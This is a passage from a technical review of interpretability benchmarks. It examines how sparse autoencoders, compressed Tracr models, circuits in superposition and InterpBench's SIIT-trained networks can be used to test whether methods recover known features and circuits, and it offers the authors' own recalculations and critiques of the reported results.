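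Two scores, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, did badly. Both set certain latents to zero and measure the effect on probes. Targeted Probe Perturbation checks that removing the latents for one class, such as a profession, harms the probe for that class more than the others. Spurious Correlation Removal checks whether removing the latents for a misleading attribute makes a biased probe less biased. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell as training went on, which would wrongly imply that an untrained dictionary is better. Chanin also built a perfect dictionary from the known directions and activations. Spurious Correlation Removal, at its usual setting of 10 removed latents, ranked this dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones.

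Sparse probing, which predicts a label from a handful of latents, did better. On synthetic data its correlation with the true match in direction reached 0.87 in one version of the task. But the probes there predict whether a given feature is firing, so this is again a test of presence. The test is also easy, since with 16 latents, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every trained dictionary, although the average match in direction ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Because the threshold is fitted as part of the probe, a latent that outputs *v* − *L*/2 instead of *v* would score just as well unless its output fell to zero.

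The audit is therefore useful mainly for comparing dictionaries of on/off features. Chanin couldn't check two of the scores against known features because they need real text or a real language model. One of them, automated interpretation, also tests only whether a feature is present.

### Known neurons in a trained language model

Korznikov and colleagues' small story model comes closer to a real network, because each MLP layer adds up exactly eight known vectors at a time. They trained a TopK autoencoder on the output of one layer, with as many latents as the layer has neurons (8,192) and the correct number of active ones. Its normalised reconstruction error was only 3.8%, but the average cosine similarity between each neuron's output vector and the closest latent was 0.465, an angle of about 62 degrees.

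A transcoder did better, with an error of 1% and a similarity of 0.709. It has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but predicts a layer's output from the layer's input instead of rebuilding the output from itself. The ranking was the same for other sparsity levels and two other types of dictionary. For the first MLP of frac_prevs, a transcoder would also avoid merging is_x with the token code, because it takes the token code as input and only has to rebuild is_x.

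This result shows that good reconstruction isn't enough to validate a dictionary, which can rebuild a layer's output well from vectors that the layer doesn't use. Korznikov and colleagues scored only directions, so the result isn't direct evidence about activation magnitudes. They know how strongly each neuron fires on every input and could have compared that with the matching latent's activation.

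### A simulation that did score size

Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, compared the sizes of latents with known graded variables in simulated data. The simulation starts with 100 hidden counts per cell, representing gene programs. It adds a technical shift, then switches each program on or off according to the cell's type, leaving about 30% on. It then sums random subsets of the programs to give the activity of 20,000 genes. An ordinary autoencoder compressed the gene data to 150 numbers, and Schuster trained sparse autoencoders on those.

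For each hidden variable, the score is the highest Pearson correlation with any latent. The table compares the sparse autoencoders with two older methods that also look for informative directions, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA):

| Method | Programs after switching | Original counts |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| PCA | 0.72 | 0.35 |
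| ICA | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Schuster describes the recovery of the switched programs as nearly perfect, especially with large dictionaries, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.74. Schuster also acknowledges that the sparse autoencoders were not significantly better than the simpler methods at recovering known variables.

Correlation takes size into account, but only loosely. It ignores scale and offset, so subtracting *L*/2 from every value does not change it. Even losing some values lowers it only a little. Suppose a count takes the values 0 to 4 equally often, and a latent outputs 0 for counts of 0, 1 and 2, 1 for a count of 3, and 2 for a count of 4. Its correlation with the count is still 0.88.

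In this simulation, the score for the switched programs hardly depends on size. A typical program's count averages 0 when it is off and 55 when it is on, and varies by only about 7 while on. Leaving aside the technical shift, we calculate that a latent that encoded only whether the program was on or off would have a correlation of 0.99 with it. We therefore can't conclude from the 0.74 that latents track the counts.

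The original counts are a fairer test of size because they vary in every cell, but when a cell's type switches a program off, its count affects no gene and no method can recover it from the data. Programs are off in 70% of cells, so even an ideal estimate would have an average correlation of at most about 0.55 with the original counts. ICA came close to that limit, while the sparse autoencoders were far below it. A latent that matched a switched program perfectly would also score badly, at about 0.09 for the typical program, because switching causes much more of the program's variation than the count does. Computing the correlation only over cells in which a program is on would show whether the latents encode the count or only whether the program is on.

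## Compressing the compiled weights

An ordinary Tracr model has no superposition for a sparse autoencoder to undo, because every variable has its own direction. Lindner and colleagues tried to create superposition by compressing the residual streams of compiled models, hoping to make the models more realistic while still knowing their variables. This mostly worked for frac_prevs, but in the sorting model, compression seems to have turned a categorical variable into a numerical one.

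### One matrix between the layers and the stream

The method adds a single matrix *W*, with *D* rows and *d* columns, to a compiled model with *D* residual dimensions. *W* reduces everything written to the stream from *D* numbers to *d*. Every layer reads the stream through the same matrix in reverse, which expands it back to *D*. Lindner and colleagues freeze all the compiled weights, so the layers do the same calculations on slightly distorted inputs.

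Each row of *W* is the direction that one of the original dimensions gets in the smaller stream. If dimension *j* has the value *x_j* and the row *w_j*, the stream contains the sum of all the *x_j w_j*. A layer that reads dimension *i* then receives

*(w_i · w_1)x_1 + (w_i · w_2)x_2 + … + (w_i · w_D)x_D*

It gets exactly *x_i* on every input only if *w_i* has length 1 and the other terms cancel or vanish. The simplest way to ensure this is to make all the rows perpendicular, but *W* has more rows than the smaller stream has dimensions, so the compressed model has to drop some of the original dimensions or let them overlap.

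Training minimises the sum of two errors. The first is the difference between the two models' outputs, measured by squared error for numbers and cross-entropy for categories. The second is the squared difference between their output vectors at each layer, summed over the layers, which is included to help preserve the original computation. Lindner and colleagues weighted the errors equally and report that other weightings gave similar results.

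They trained *W* for 300,000 steps on batches of 256 inputs. The optimizer was AdamW, a common form of gradient descent, with a weight decay of 0.1. The learning rate fell from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ over the first half of training. Each run took one to four hours on two CPU cores. Training changes only *W*, which has just 84 entries for frac_prevs in six dimensions.

Lindner and colleagues could also have used a different matrix for each layer, used separate matrices for reading and writing, or retrained the layers themselves. They note that more freedom could make the models more realistic but would do less to enforce the known computation.

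### The fraction model in six dimensions

The frac_prevs model shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 with essentially no loss of performance. Below 6, its error began to rise.

To see what *W* had kept, Lindner and colleagues computed the dot product of every pair of its rows in an eight-dimensional version. The directions for the token "x", is_x and frac_prevs mostly had their own dimensions. The directions for "a", "b" and "c" had disappeared, which does no harm because no layer reads them. The position codes remained, but their directions overlapped. Lindner and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that networks store rarely active variables in superposition when they don't occur together. The position codes fit this pattern because only one is active at each token.

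PCA, also limited to eight dimensions, did not distinguish what the program uses from what it doesn't. The variances in the final residual stream show why. For random four-letter inputs made from "a", "b", "c" and "x", leaving out "bos", the token codes and the position codes each have a total variance of 0.75, while is_x has a variance of 0.19 and frac_prevs only 0.10.

PCA keeps the directions with the most variance. The direction that distinguishes "a" from "b" has a variance of 0.25, although the program doesn't need it. Among the directions that vary at all, the one with the least variance (0.04) consists mostly of frac_prevs, the model's answer. PCA would therefore discard much of that answer before it discarded the difference between "a" and "b".

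In the trained *W*, is_x and the token "x" also shared part of their directions. Lindner and colleagues suggest this is because the two encode similar information. The overlap can be harmless. Suppose the row for is_x has a squared length of 0.8 and a dot product of 0.2 with the row for the token "x". By the reading formula, a layer that reads is_x after the first MLP gets 0.8 times is_x plus 0.2 times the token code. These two values are always equal by then, so the result is exactly is_x.

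### What an overlap does to a number

Overlap between unrelated variables is more damaging. If frac_prevs has an overlap of 0.1 with a variable whose value is 1, a stored 1/3 reads as 0.433. With inputs of up to three tokens, the possible fractions are 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 1, so this reading is closer to 1/2 than to the correct value, 1/3. A cutoff at 0.5 would remove the same error from a one-hot entry.

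More generally, a component that rounds to the nearest possible value can tolerate an error of up to half the distance to the next one:

| Stored value | Nearest alternative | Error it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot entry, 0 or 1 | 1 or 0 | 0.5 |
| Fraction 1/3, up to three tokens | 1/2 | 0.083 |
| Count of 3, stored as 1/4 | 1/5, a count of 4 | 0.025 |
| Fraction 1/10, up to ten tokens | 1/9 | 0.0056 |

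Two random directions in *d* dimensions typically have an overlap of about 1/√*d*. An overlap below 0.5 takes only a handful of dimensions, but one below 0.0056 takes more than 32,000. A finely graded number therefore needs either its own direction or overlaps that training has arranged very precisely.

This would explain why is_x and frac_prevs mostly kept their own dimensions while the position codes overlapped, but Lindner and colleagues did not test it. Their own explanation, that only one position code is active at a time, also fits the result. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could set the overlap between chosen rows of *W* to several fixed values and measure the error at each value.

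Much also depends on the component that reads the encoding. The values of is_x are always 0 or 1, so a cutoff could correct small errors in them, but the attention head that reads is_x has no cutoff and averages the values it receives, errors included.

Position codes are one-hot, yet the same head is very sensitive to errors in them because Tracr multiplies attention scores by 100. If interference at the token "c" in "xacx" raises the score for "x" from 1 to 1.01, the weights change from 1/3 each to 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, and the head outputs a fraction of 0.58 instead of 1/3. A head that looks up a single position is much less sensitive. The correct position scores 1 and the next-highest score is 1/2, for "bos", so an error of 0.1 makes no practical difference.

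The compressed model can work with overlapping position codes, probably because these codes are the same for every input. Their overlaps with one another always change the scores in the same way, so training only has to balance one fixed table of overlaps. If position codes overlapped with token codes, the errors would change with the text, and no fixed adjustment could remove them.

### A category that became a number

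After compression, the sorting model still sorted with nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs differed from those of the original model. Their average cosine similarity stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction.

Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to target_pos, the variable for each number's place in the sorted list. The compiled model stores it as a one-hot code, while the compressed model seems to use only one dimension, so they concluded that the compressed model probably stores the position as a number. They based this on comparing average layer outputs and didn't confirm it by patching the supposed number.

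*W* could make this change without altering any layer. Suppose it maps the directions for targets 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 0, *u*, 2*u*, 3*u* and 4*u*, where *u* is a unit vector. The MLP still outputs a one-hot code for target 3, but the stream receives 3*u*, which represents the target as a magnitude.

The next attention head has to move each number to its target position, but a magnitude alone isn't enough for that. For the output at position *i*, the head should choose the input number whose target *t* equals *i*. With the assignment above and the position codes left intact, the frozen weights instead give each number a score equal to the product *ti*. At every position after the first, this score is highest for the largest target, so the largest number would fill almost the whole list.

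A suitable score is

*ti − t²/2*

This score is highest at *t* = *i*, but it requires each token to supply *t*² as well as *t*. Subtracting *i*²/2 instead would not help, because it would lower every score by the same amount.

So if the compressed model really uses one dimension for target_pos, the head needs a second function of *t* from somewhere else. There is a candidate already in the stream. To count the smaller numbers, the previous attention layer wrote 1/(1 + *t*), which normally remains there. A head that received both *t* and this magnitude could use the score

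*−(1 + t) − (1 + i)²/(1 + t)*

This is also highest at *t* = *i*. For output position 3, the scores are:

| Target *t* | 3*t* | 3*t* − *t*²/2 | −(1 + *t*) − 16/(1 + *t*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −17 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | −10 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | −8.33 |
| 3 | 9 | **4.5** | **−8** |
| 4 | **12** | 4 | −8.2 |

The frozen head reads only the target_pos dimensions, but *W* can mix some of 1/(1 + *t*) into them through an overlap. Whether the trained model does this is unknown. The algebra does rule out a head that sorts correctly using only a target stored on one linear scale.

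### What remains known

Lindner and colleagues call the change of encoding a setback, because the compiler's labels are no longer an exact ground truth, but also an opportunity to study how networks tend to represent information. The setback affects any benchmark that scores encodings. A tool that correctly reported that the compressed sorting model encodes a variable as a number would lose points because the compiler's label is "one-hot".

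Because *W* and the frozen layers are still known, a researcher could check whether the rows for the five targets lie on a line and update the label. Updating the claims about which variables each component uses would take more work. In the uncompressed frac_prevs model, changing the code for the token "x" after the first MLP has no effect on the output. With the overlap of 0.2 from the earlier example, the same edit would have a quarter of the effect of changing is_x, since the head now reads 0.2 times the token code and 0.8 times is_x.

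Cosine similarity exposed the problem in the sorting model, but it could easily miss an error in a magnitude. At the token "c", the final frac_prevs stream contains three 1s and the fraction 1/3. If a compressed model stored 1/2 instead of 1/3, the cosine similarity would be 0.996. Comparing only what the attention layer adds would give a similarity of exactly 1, because the layer adds a single positive number in both cases.

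Squared error has a related weakness. Confusing 1/9 with 1/10 adds about 0.0001 to the layer error, whereas activating the wrong entry of a one-hot code adds 2. Giving the layer error more weight wouldn't change this ratio. A stricter loss for magnitudes could divide each error by the distance to the nearest other value, so that mistaking a value for its nearest neighbour adds the same amount to the loss for every value.

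Gupta and colleagues instead object that linear compression leaves the model's structure unchanged. In frac_prevs, the first attention layer and the last MLP output only zeros, which remain zeros when multiplied by *W*. A circuit-finding method could therefore still exclude both layers just by checking whether their outputs are always zero. Gupta and colleagues' alternative, SIIT, trains a new network to respond to patching as the compiled one does.

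### Rotating instead of compressing

Rotation is safer than compression if the aim is only to hide the variables from someone who prints the stream. It uses a square *W* whose rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Every unwanted term in the reading formula is then zero, so each layer receives exactly what it received before. A fraction of 1/3 spread evenly over 14 coordinates would appear as about 0.09 in each, but a linear probe could still recover it exactly.

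Rotation also imitates a real property of trained models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of the language model Pythia-70m, trained from different random starting points. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed the activations of another worse than a constant would. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two copies on one batch of activations, the autoencoder worked almost as well as on the copy it was trained on. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

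Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with this. The dictionary vectors of autoencoders trained on different copies had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, whereas a random rotation should leave corresponding vectors almost perpendicular. Still, the successful transfer after rotation is good evidence that the copies store much of the same information in different coordinates. An interpretability tool that works only when variables lie on the axes would fail on such models, and testing it on a rotated Tracr model would reveal this.

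A rotated model has no more superposition than the original, though, and its empty layers are still empty.

### A second attempt at superposition

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, repeated the compression on Tracr programs that reverse and sort lists of up to five numbers. They changed the method by weighting the layer error a hundred times as heavily as the output error, and by adding a ReLU after expanding the stream so that small negative interference would become zero.

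The ReLU helps one-hot codes, most of whose entries should be zero, but does little for magnitudes. An interference of −0.1 turns a stored 1/3 into 0.233, which passes through unchanged because it is positive. The ReLU would also erase the negative half of any variable that runs from −1 to 1, such as the output of pair_balance.

To measure superposition, Bereska and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the final layer's activations and calculated each latent's share *p_i* of the total activation. They then computed the number of "effective features" as

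*F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)*

If *n* latents have equal shares, *F* is *n*. Bereska and colleagues speak of superposition only when *F* exceeds the number of dimensions.

The compressed models never showed superposition. Under compression, *F* settled at about 12 for reversal, which started with 45 dimensions, and about 10 for sorting. Transformers with the same architecture trained from scratch reached the same values. With further compression, the number of effective features fell with the number of dimensions, and performance eventually collapsed. The researchers suspect that superposition did not appear because it needs variables that are inactive on most inputs, while a sorting program uses nearly all of its variables every time.

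This is evidence that compressing a compiled model doesn't automatically produce superposition. It doesn't contradict the overlapping position codes in frac_prevs, because that is a different program and directions can overlap even when *F* is no larger than the number of dimensions. A model can also save dimensions without superposition by dropping variables or re-encoding them, as the sorting model of Lindner and colleagues apparently did. Bereska and colleagues don't report which encodings their compressed models used.

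Their count is also a poor guide when numbers are stored as magnitudes, because *F* depends on how large the activations are. If three latents represent three independent variables and have average activations of 1, 1 and 0.1, *F* is 2.34. The third variable then counts as only a third of a feature, although the network needs a full dimension for it to read it exactly.

### Packing many programs into one network

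If a single program uses too many of its variables at once, researchers can instead combine many programs and use only a few at a time. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found a way to write many small networks into a larger one that has fewer neurons than the small networks have in total. Each small network is spread over several neurons of the large one, and different small networks share neurons. Apollo Research suggested building this into a more sophisticated version of Tracr, which could produce realistic test models with known circuits. These models could also have enough features for the dictionary tests that Gupta and colleagues left out.

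The original calculation underestimated how quickly errors grow from layer to layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrects it for networks made only of MLP layers. If each small circuit has *d* neurons per layer, the large network has *D*, and *z* circuits are active at once, the large network can hold roughly

*D²/(z²d²)*

circuits, ignoring logarithmic factors. It could store exponentially many variables if it didn't have to compute with them. Computation is harder because active circuits leak into the inactive circuits that share their neurons, and this leakage returns as noise in the next layer. The construction therefore requires inactive circuits to ignore small inputs.

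*Rotations in Superposition* tested the idea with hand-coded weights. The test also compares a category with magnitudes, because each small circuit stores both. The category is an indicator that is 1 if the circuit is on and 0 if it is off. The magnitudes are the components of a two-dimensional vector, which the circuit rotates by a fixed angle at each layer while it is on. The experiment packed 557 circuits of four neurons into layers of 1,000 neurons, less than half of the 2,228 they would need if they shared no neurons.

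At each layer, the indicator α passes through the function

*ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5)*

which is 0 when α is below 0.25 and 1 when α is above 0.75. It is the same two-neuron step that Tracr uses for its buckets, with a gentler slope. Errors of up to 0.25 disappear. The rotating vector has no such protection because all its intermediate values are meaningful, so each layer passes on the errors it receives and adds new ones.

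In the early layers, the indicators of active circuits stayed exact, as predicted, while errors in the vectors accumulated. The average vector was better than a trivial guess for four of the five rotations with one active circuit, and for three with more. The vectors for all 557 circuits beat the guess for only two rotations when one circuit was active, and for only one rotation when two were active. Eventually the noise became large enough to switch on circuits that should have been off, and then the errors grew rapidly everywhere.

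This supports the argument that overlap harms magnitudes more than categories, but it also shows that categories are protected only up to a limit. If numbers can take only a finite list of values, a packed version of Tracr could protect them by rounding them in an MLP, which would take two neurons for each boundary between values. Counts and fractions with closely spaced values would still tolerate only small errors.

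Attention would be another obstacle. Apollo Research was still working out the error bounds for attention layers, and the later constructions don't include them. The factor of 100 in Tracr's attention scores would be a particular problem for programs like frac_prevs. Training can balance the overlaps between position codes in a single compressed program because they never change, but the interference in a packed network would depend on which other programs were active. No packed Tracr model seems to have been published.

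Training might also produce superposition more readily with a different loss. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) studies a small network that has to compute more ReLU functions than it has neurons. Bhagat and colleagues showed in 2025 that an earlier version of this network did not really compute in superposition. The new version minimises the fourth power of the error instead of the square, and seems to compute in superposition by giving each input its own sparse pattern of neurons.

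A higher exponent on the error penalizes rare, large errors more heavily relative to frequent, small ones. A network that ignores a function needed on 1% of inputs might make an error of 1 on those inputs and none on the rest, while one that shares neurons between functions might make an error of 0.1 on every input. The average squared error is 0.01 for both, but the average fourth power of the error is 0.01 for the first and 0.0001 for the second.

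Tracr's compression uses squared error for each layer, which favours many small errors over a few large ones. This would suit one-hot codes better than magnitudes, since an error of 0.1 is enough to bring a stored 1/3 closer to 1/2 than to its original value. Changing the exponent would be an easy experiment.

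## Retraining a network to follow the compiled program

Gupta and colleagues train a new transformer from random weights instead of compressing a compiled model. The Tracr model provides the training targets, which are the correct outputs and how those outputs should change when someone patches a component.

### Learning from patches

Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced interchange intervention training (IIT) in 2022. It uses the same swaps as DAS. DAS searches a frozen network for the place where a variable is stored, whereas IIT fixes the place in advance and trains the network to store the variable there.

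For frac_prevs, the researcher first decides which parts of the new network should match the two working parts of the Tracr model, for example its first MLP and one head in its second layer. Each training step then takes two inputs, such as the base "xacx" and the source "aaxx". If the Tracr model runs on the base with its MLP output taken from the source, it returns 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/2, the source's fractions. Training pushes the new network to return the same numbers when its own first MLP gets the same treatment. In symbols, the loss is

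*Loss( T(b, s, V), N(b, s, Π(V)) )*

Here *T(b, s, V)* is the Tracr model's output on base *b* when variable *V* takes its value from source *s*, *N* is the new network's corresponding output, and *Π(V)* is the component assigned to *V*. The loss is cross-entropy for categorical outputs and squared error for numerical ones.

IIT never swaps a component that has no counterpart in the program, so nothing stops such a component from affecting the output. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a network that should compute 3*x* + 2 and has three nodes, only one of them in the circuit. One way it can go wrong is if the circuit's node computes 3*x* while the other two compute *x* and −*x*, and the network adds all three plus 2:

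| Swap, with base *x* = 1 and source *x* = 4 | Output | Output the program implies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| The circuit's node | 14 | 14 |
| The node computing *x* | 8 | 5 |

IIT tests only the first two rows, and the network passes both.

### The strictness loss

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds the third row to the training. It replaces the activation of a component outside the circuit with that component's activation on another input, and penalises any departure from the correct output for the base input. Gupta and colleagues call this penalty the strictness loss. A third loss, the behaviour loss, compares the unpatched output with the correct one.

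For frac_prevs, the new network must therefore output the correct fractions when no component is replaced, the source's fractions when either circuit component is replaced with the source's, and the base's fractions when any other component is replaced that way. Gupta and colleagues take a separate gradient step for each loss and stop when the network passes every test of both kinds on held-out inputs.

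The strictness loss works well on most programs. Gupta and colleagues measured how often swapping a single component changed the output. Under IIT, swapping any of several components outside the circuit often changed it, while under SIIT almost none had this effect. The fraction model was the worst of the 16 main program models, even though Gupta and colleagues gave its strictness loss a weight of 10, against 0.4 to 1 for the others. Swapping a component outside its circuit moved the output by 0.05 or more in 9% of cases, compared with at most 4% in any other model.

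Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso point out in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (2024) that swapping outside components one at a time leaves a loophole. Suppose two spare heads both duplicate the circuit's work, and a later MLP discards whichever output differs from the rest. Swapping either head alone changes nothing, even though the network relies on the pair. Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore swapped each outside component with probability one half, so the network sometimes had to work without any of them. They also merged the three gradient steps into one, which worked once they made the influence of past steps on the optimiser decay faster. Gupta and colleagues adopted both changes for the models they trained later.

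### The 86 models

InterpBench contains 86 models. Gupta and colleagues count 85 that follow Tracr programs and one that follows a simplified circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. The language model GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 came from TracrBench, a 2024 collection of RASP programs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) instead counts 84 program models and two for IOI. The difference probably comes from a program that removes repeated tokens, which appears in both of the original paper's lists.

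The new networks have up to four attention heads per layer, while the compiled ones usually have one or two, so some heads can lie outside the circuit. The fraction model has two layers, each with four heads and an MLP, and its circuit uses two of these ten components. Training usually took one to eight hours on one graphics card.

The collection is less varied than its size suggests. Many programs apply a function to each token separately, such as squaring it or checking whether it is prime, which a single MLP can do. Tan and colleagues found that 48 of the 84 program models have the same circuit as one of eight others. They dropped these 48 duplicates and one model whose released weights are defective.

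Only two of the main 16 models, the fraction model and the bracket program pair_balance, output a number as a magnitude. The 69 models added later include one more, a version of frac_prevs for longer inputs. Even the programs for square roots and hyperbolic tangents choose their answer from a list of possible values.

SIIT doesn't always succeed. Tan and colleagues tried it on 30 more TracrBench programs and got eight usable models. One program didn't compile within the time limit, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on held-out inputs. These programs may have been harder than average, since TracrBench has 121 according to Sun and Toneva, and InterpBench had already used 59. In Gupta and colleagues' own tests, changing only the random seed moved the share of passed swap tests by eight or nine percentage points on average after 20 passes through the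 data. Mueller and colleagues needed 70 hours on an H100, a much faster card, to train their own IOI model for the MIB benchmark.

### How natural the models look

Gupta and colleagues wanted networks that resemble those trained in the ordinary way, so they compared four versions of frac_prevs: the Tracr model, an SIIT model, an IIT model and a "natural" model trained only on correct outputs. They made a histogram of each model's weights and computed its KL divergence from the natural model's histogram. The divergence is 0 when two histograms are identical.

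For their second measure, they ran ACDC on each model at a range of thresholds, replaced the components it rejected with their averages, and recorded the remaining accuracy. They correlated these accuracies with those of the natural model.

| Model | Divergence from natural weights, frac_prevs | Correlation with natural model, average of five programs |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
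| IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Both kinds of retraining bring the models much closer to natural ones. The weight histogram is a weak test of this, though, because it ignores each weight's position. Shuffling the entries of a weight matrix would destroy the computation but leave the histogram unchanged. Most Tracr weights are also exactly zero, so almost any network trained by gradient descent would look more natural by this measure.

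On both measures, IIT, the looser method, looks slightly more natural than the stricter one, although its models are less faithful to the circuit. Gupta and colleagues consider the differences too small to support a claim, but they offer a plausible reason for the higher correlation, which is that IIT doesn't constrain the components outside the circuit. Nothing forces the components of a natural model to stay idle, so forcing eight of ten to have no effect makes a network less like one. If so, getting a known circuit means giving up some realism, and the best network for a benchmark won't be the one with the most natural scores.

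### Comparing circuit-discovery methods

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main models to compare five ways of finding circuits, including ACDC, subnetwork probing, and a variant of subnetwork probing that masks connections instead of components.

The other two use attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every patch from a few runs of the network instead of running a separate patch for every connection. It multiplies the change that a patch would make to an activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation. The version with integrated gradients used here averages the gradient over ten points between the original activation and its replacement.

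Each method got an area-under-the-curve score for every model. The table compares ACDC with the other four methods. The effect size is the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference.

| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.028 | 0.541 |
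| Attribution patching | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.555 |

ACDC clearly beat plain attribution patching and the component version of subnetwork probing. Gupta and colleagues also call it substantially better than the connection version, but the effect size of 0.541 doesn't support that, because even a small effect starts at 0.56 on the scale they use.

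The p-value of 0.028 seems too low for such a small effect. The reported test is Mann-Whitney, which compares two unpaired groups, but we calculate that it would give a p-value of about 0.7 with 16 scores in each group. The published values fit a paired test, which compares the methods model by model. If that test was used, ACDC beat the connection version fairly consistently, but by a small margin.

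Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in the SIIT models were very small, possibly because training had continued until the models passed every test. They suggest that this hurt the methods that depend on gradients. The explanation makes sense for models that output categories. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9999, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that answer's score is only −0.0001, however much the answer depends on a given component. The version that uses integrated gradients also samples points where the answer becomes uncertain or wrong. The gradient is large there, which would explain that version's good results.

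Small gradients can't fully explain the result, because the score depends only on how a method ranks the connections, and making every gradient ten times smaller wouldn't change the ranking. More likely, the gradient at a confident answer poorly predicts the effect of a large patch. The explanation also fits the two numerical models less well, because attribution patching used the absolute error for these, and its gradient doesn't shrink as the error does.

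Tan and colleagues later trained a single network to recognise circuits, using the known circuits of some models as examples, and tested it on 16 other models. Its median score was 0.946. A version that classified each connection without information from the others scored 0.926, so the activations and gradients at a connection are nearly enough to classify it. This result may be partly an artefact of SIIT, which trains components outside the circuit to have no effect. A network trained on such models could learn to detect components that have no effect, which would help much less with a natural model.

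### The fraction model without its other components

If the circuit of an SIIT model is complete, the model should still work when everything outside it is ablated. Gupta and colleagues replaced all the outside components with their averages. Accuracy was between 63% and 100% for the 14 main models that output a category, 53% for pair_balance, and zero for frac_prevs.

They counted a numerical output as wrong if it was off by 0.05 or more, and they also tried looser limits for frac_prevs. Its outputs lie between 0 and 1, so a fixed answer can do well at a loose limit. For comparison, we calculated the best fixed answer for random four-token inputs made from "a", "b", "c" and "x":

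| Allowed error | Circuit alone | Best fixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0% | 51% (always 0) |
| 0.1 | 28.9% | 51% (always 0) |
| 0.25 | 84.1% | 87% (always 1/4) |
| 0.5 | 98.9% | 100% (always 1/2) |

The benchmark's inputs may have a somewhat different distribution, but the 84.1% is clearly no sign that the circuit works on its own.

The first of two explanations Gupta and colleagues give is that numerical tasks are more sensitive to error. A categorical model picks the answer with the highest score, so an error matters only if it lifts a wrong answer above the right one, while every error in a fraction counts. This is true, so the categorical models could contain errors of similar size that don't show up in their accuracy. The fraction model may have faced a stricter test, but that test is appropriate for numbers because a fraction that is off by 0.25 is wrong for any practical purpose.

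The other explanation is that ablating many components at once can push a network into states that don't occur in normal use. A simpler explanation may also apply, which is that small shifts add up. Replacing one of the eight outside components with its average rarely moved the output by as much as 0.05, but eight shifts of just under 0.05 in the same direction would total almost 0.4. Most of the observed errors were between 0.1 and 0.5, so small contributions that each pass the test could account for the whole failure.

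A score of exactly zero also suggests a systematic shift, since random errors would leave some outputs close to correct by chance. If the ablated model returned every fraction plus 0.2, the circuit would still compute the fraction, and subtracting a constant would correct the output. If the outputs barely depended on the input, the known circuit would be wrong. The published accuracies can't distinguish these cases, but a plot of the ablated outputs against the correct fractions would.

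Replacing single components with zeros changed the output more often. In pair_balance, zeroing a component outside the circuit changed the output 75% of the time for the median component and every time for the worst. The strictness loss allows this because it only requires that such a component make no difference when its activation is replaced with one from another input, and a component that always adds the same vector meets that requirement. Removing the vector directly shifts a numerical answer, but often doesn't change which category scores highest. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may not be "entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

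This matters for testing circuit-finding methods on the fraction model. If a method evaluates a circuit by ablating everything else, the benchmark's official circuit would fail, and the method would add components until the fractions came out right. The benchmark would count those additions as mistakes.

The later version for longer inputs is probably a better choice. Gupta and colleagues trained it with joint swaps of components outside its circuit, and it passed 99.98% of the strictness tests. They don't report how it performs when all of those components are ablated.

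### What the first MLP stores

SIIT determines which component carries a variable, but not how the component encodes it. In the fraction model, it doesn't force the first MLP to compute is_x. The MLP could write a different vector for each of "a", "b", "c" and "x", and the head in the next layer could extract whether the token is an "x". Swapping the MLP's output would still produce the source's fractions, so all three losses would be zero. The label "is_x" therefore describes the information the head uses, which may be only part of what the MLP writes.

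The model has less freedom in how it represents the last step. Ignoring normalisation, a transformer's output is a linear function of its final residual stream, so a model trained to output the fraction has to store it as a magnitude along the output direction. The last MLP can't supply it, because the strictness loss requires the output to stay the same when that MLP is swapped. So the head must write the fraction, as in the Tracr model.

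Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on is_x in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* They gave language models access to InterpBench networks and asked them to explain each circuit component by observing it, proposing a hypothesis and testing that hypothesis with patches. On frac_prevs, their main example, an agent noticed that the first MLP's output vector has a different length for "x" than for other tokens, and guessed that the MLP detects "x". Swapping the MLP's output between "x" and other tokens then changed the fractions as if is_x had flipped.

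A difference in vector length is consistent with a magnitude that is near 0 for other tokens and larger for "x". It is also consistent with a separate vector for each of the four tokens, as long as the one for "x" is longer or shorter than the rest. Distinguishing the two would require checking whether "a", "b" and "c" produce the same vector.

Graded edits are less informative here than in a Tracr model with a multi-valued number. If attention stays fixed, the head computes a linear function of the MLP's output, so a vector halfway between those for "a" and "x" counts as half an "x" under either encoding. Programs that count with selector_width would make a better test, because the compiled head passes the count to an MLP as a single number, 1/(1 + *w*). SIIT requires only that the same information pass from the head to the MLP, so a retrained head might spread the count over several directions,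 though nobody seems to have checked.

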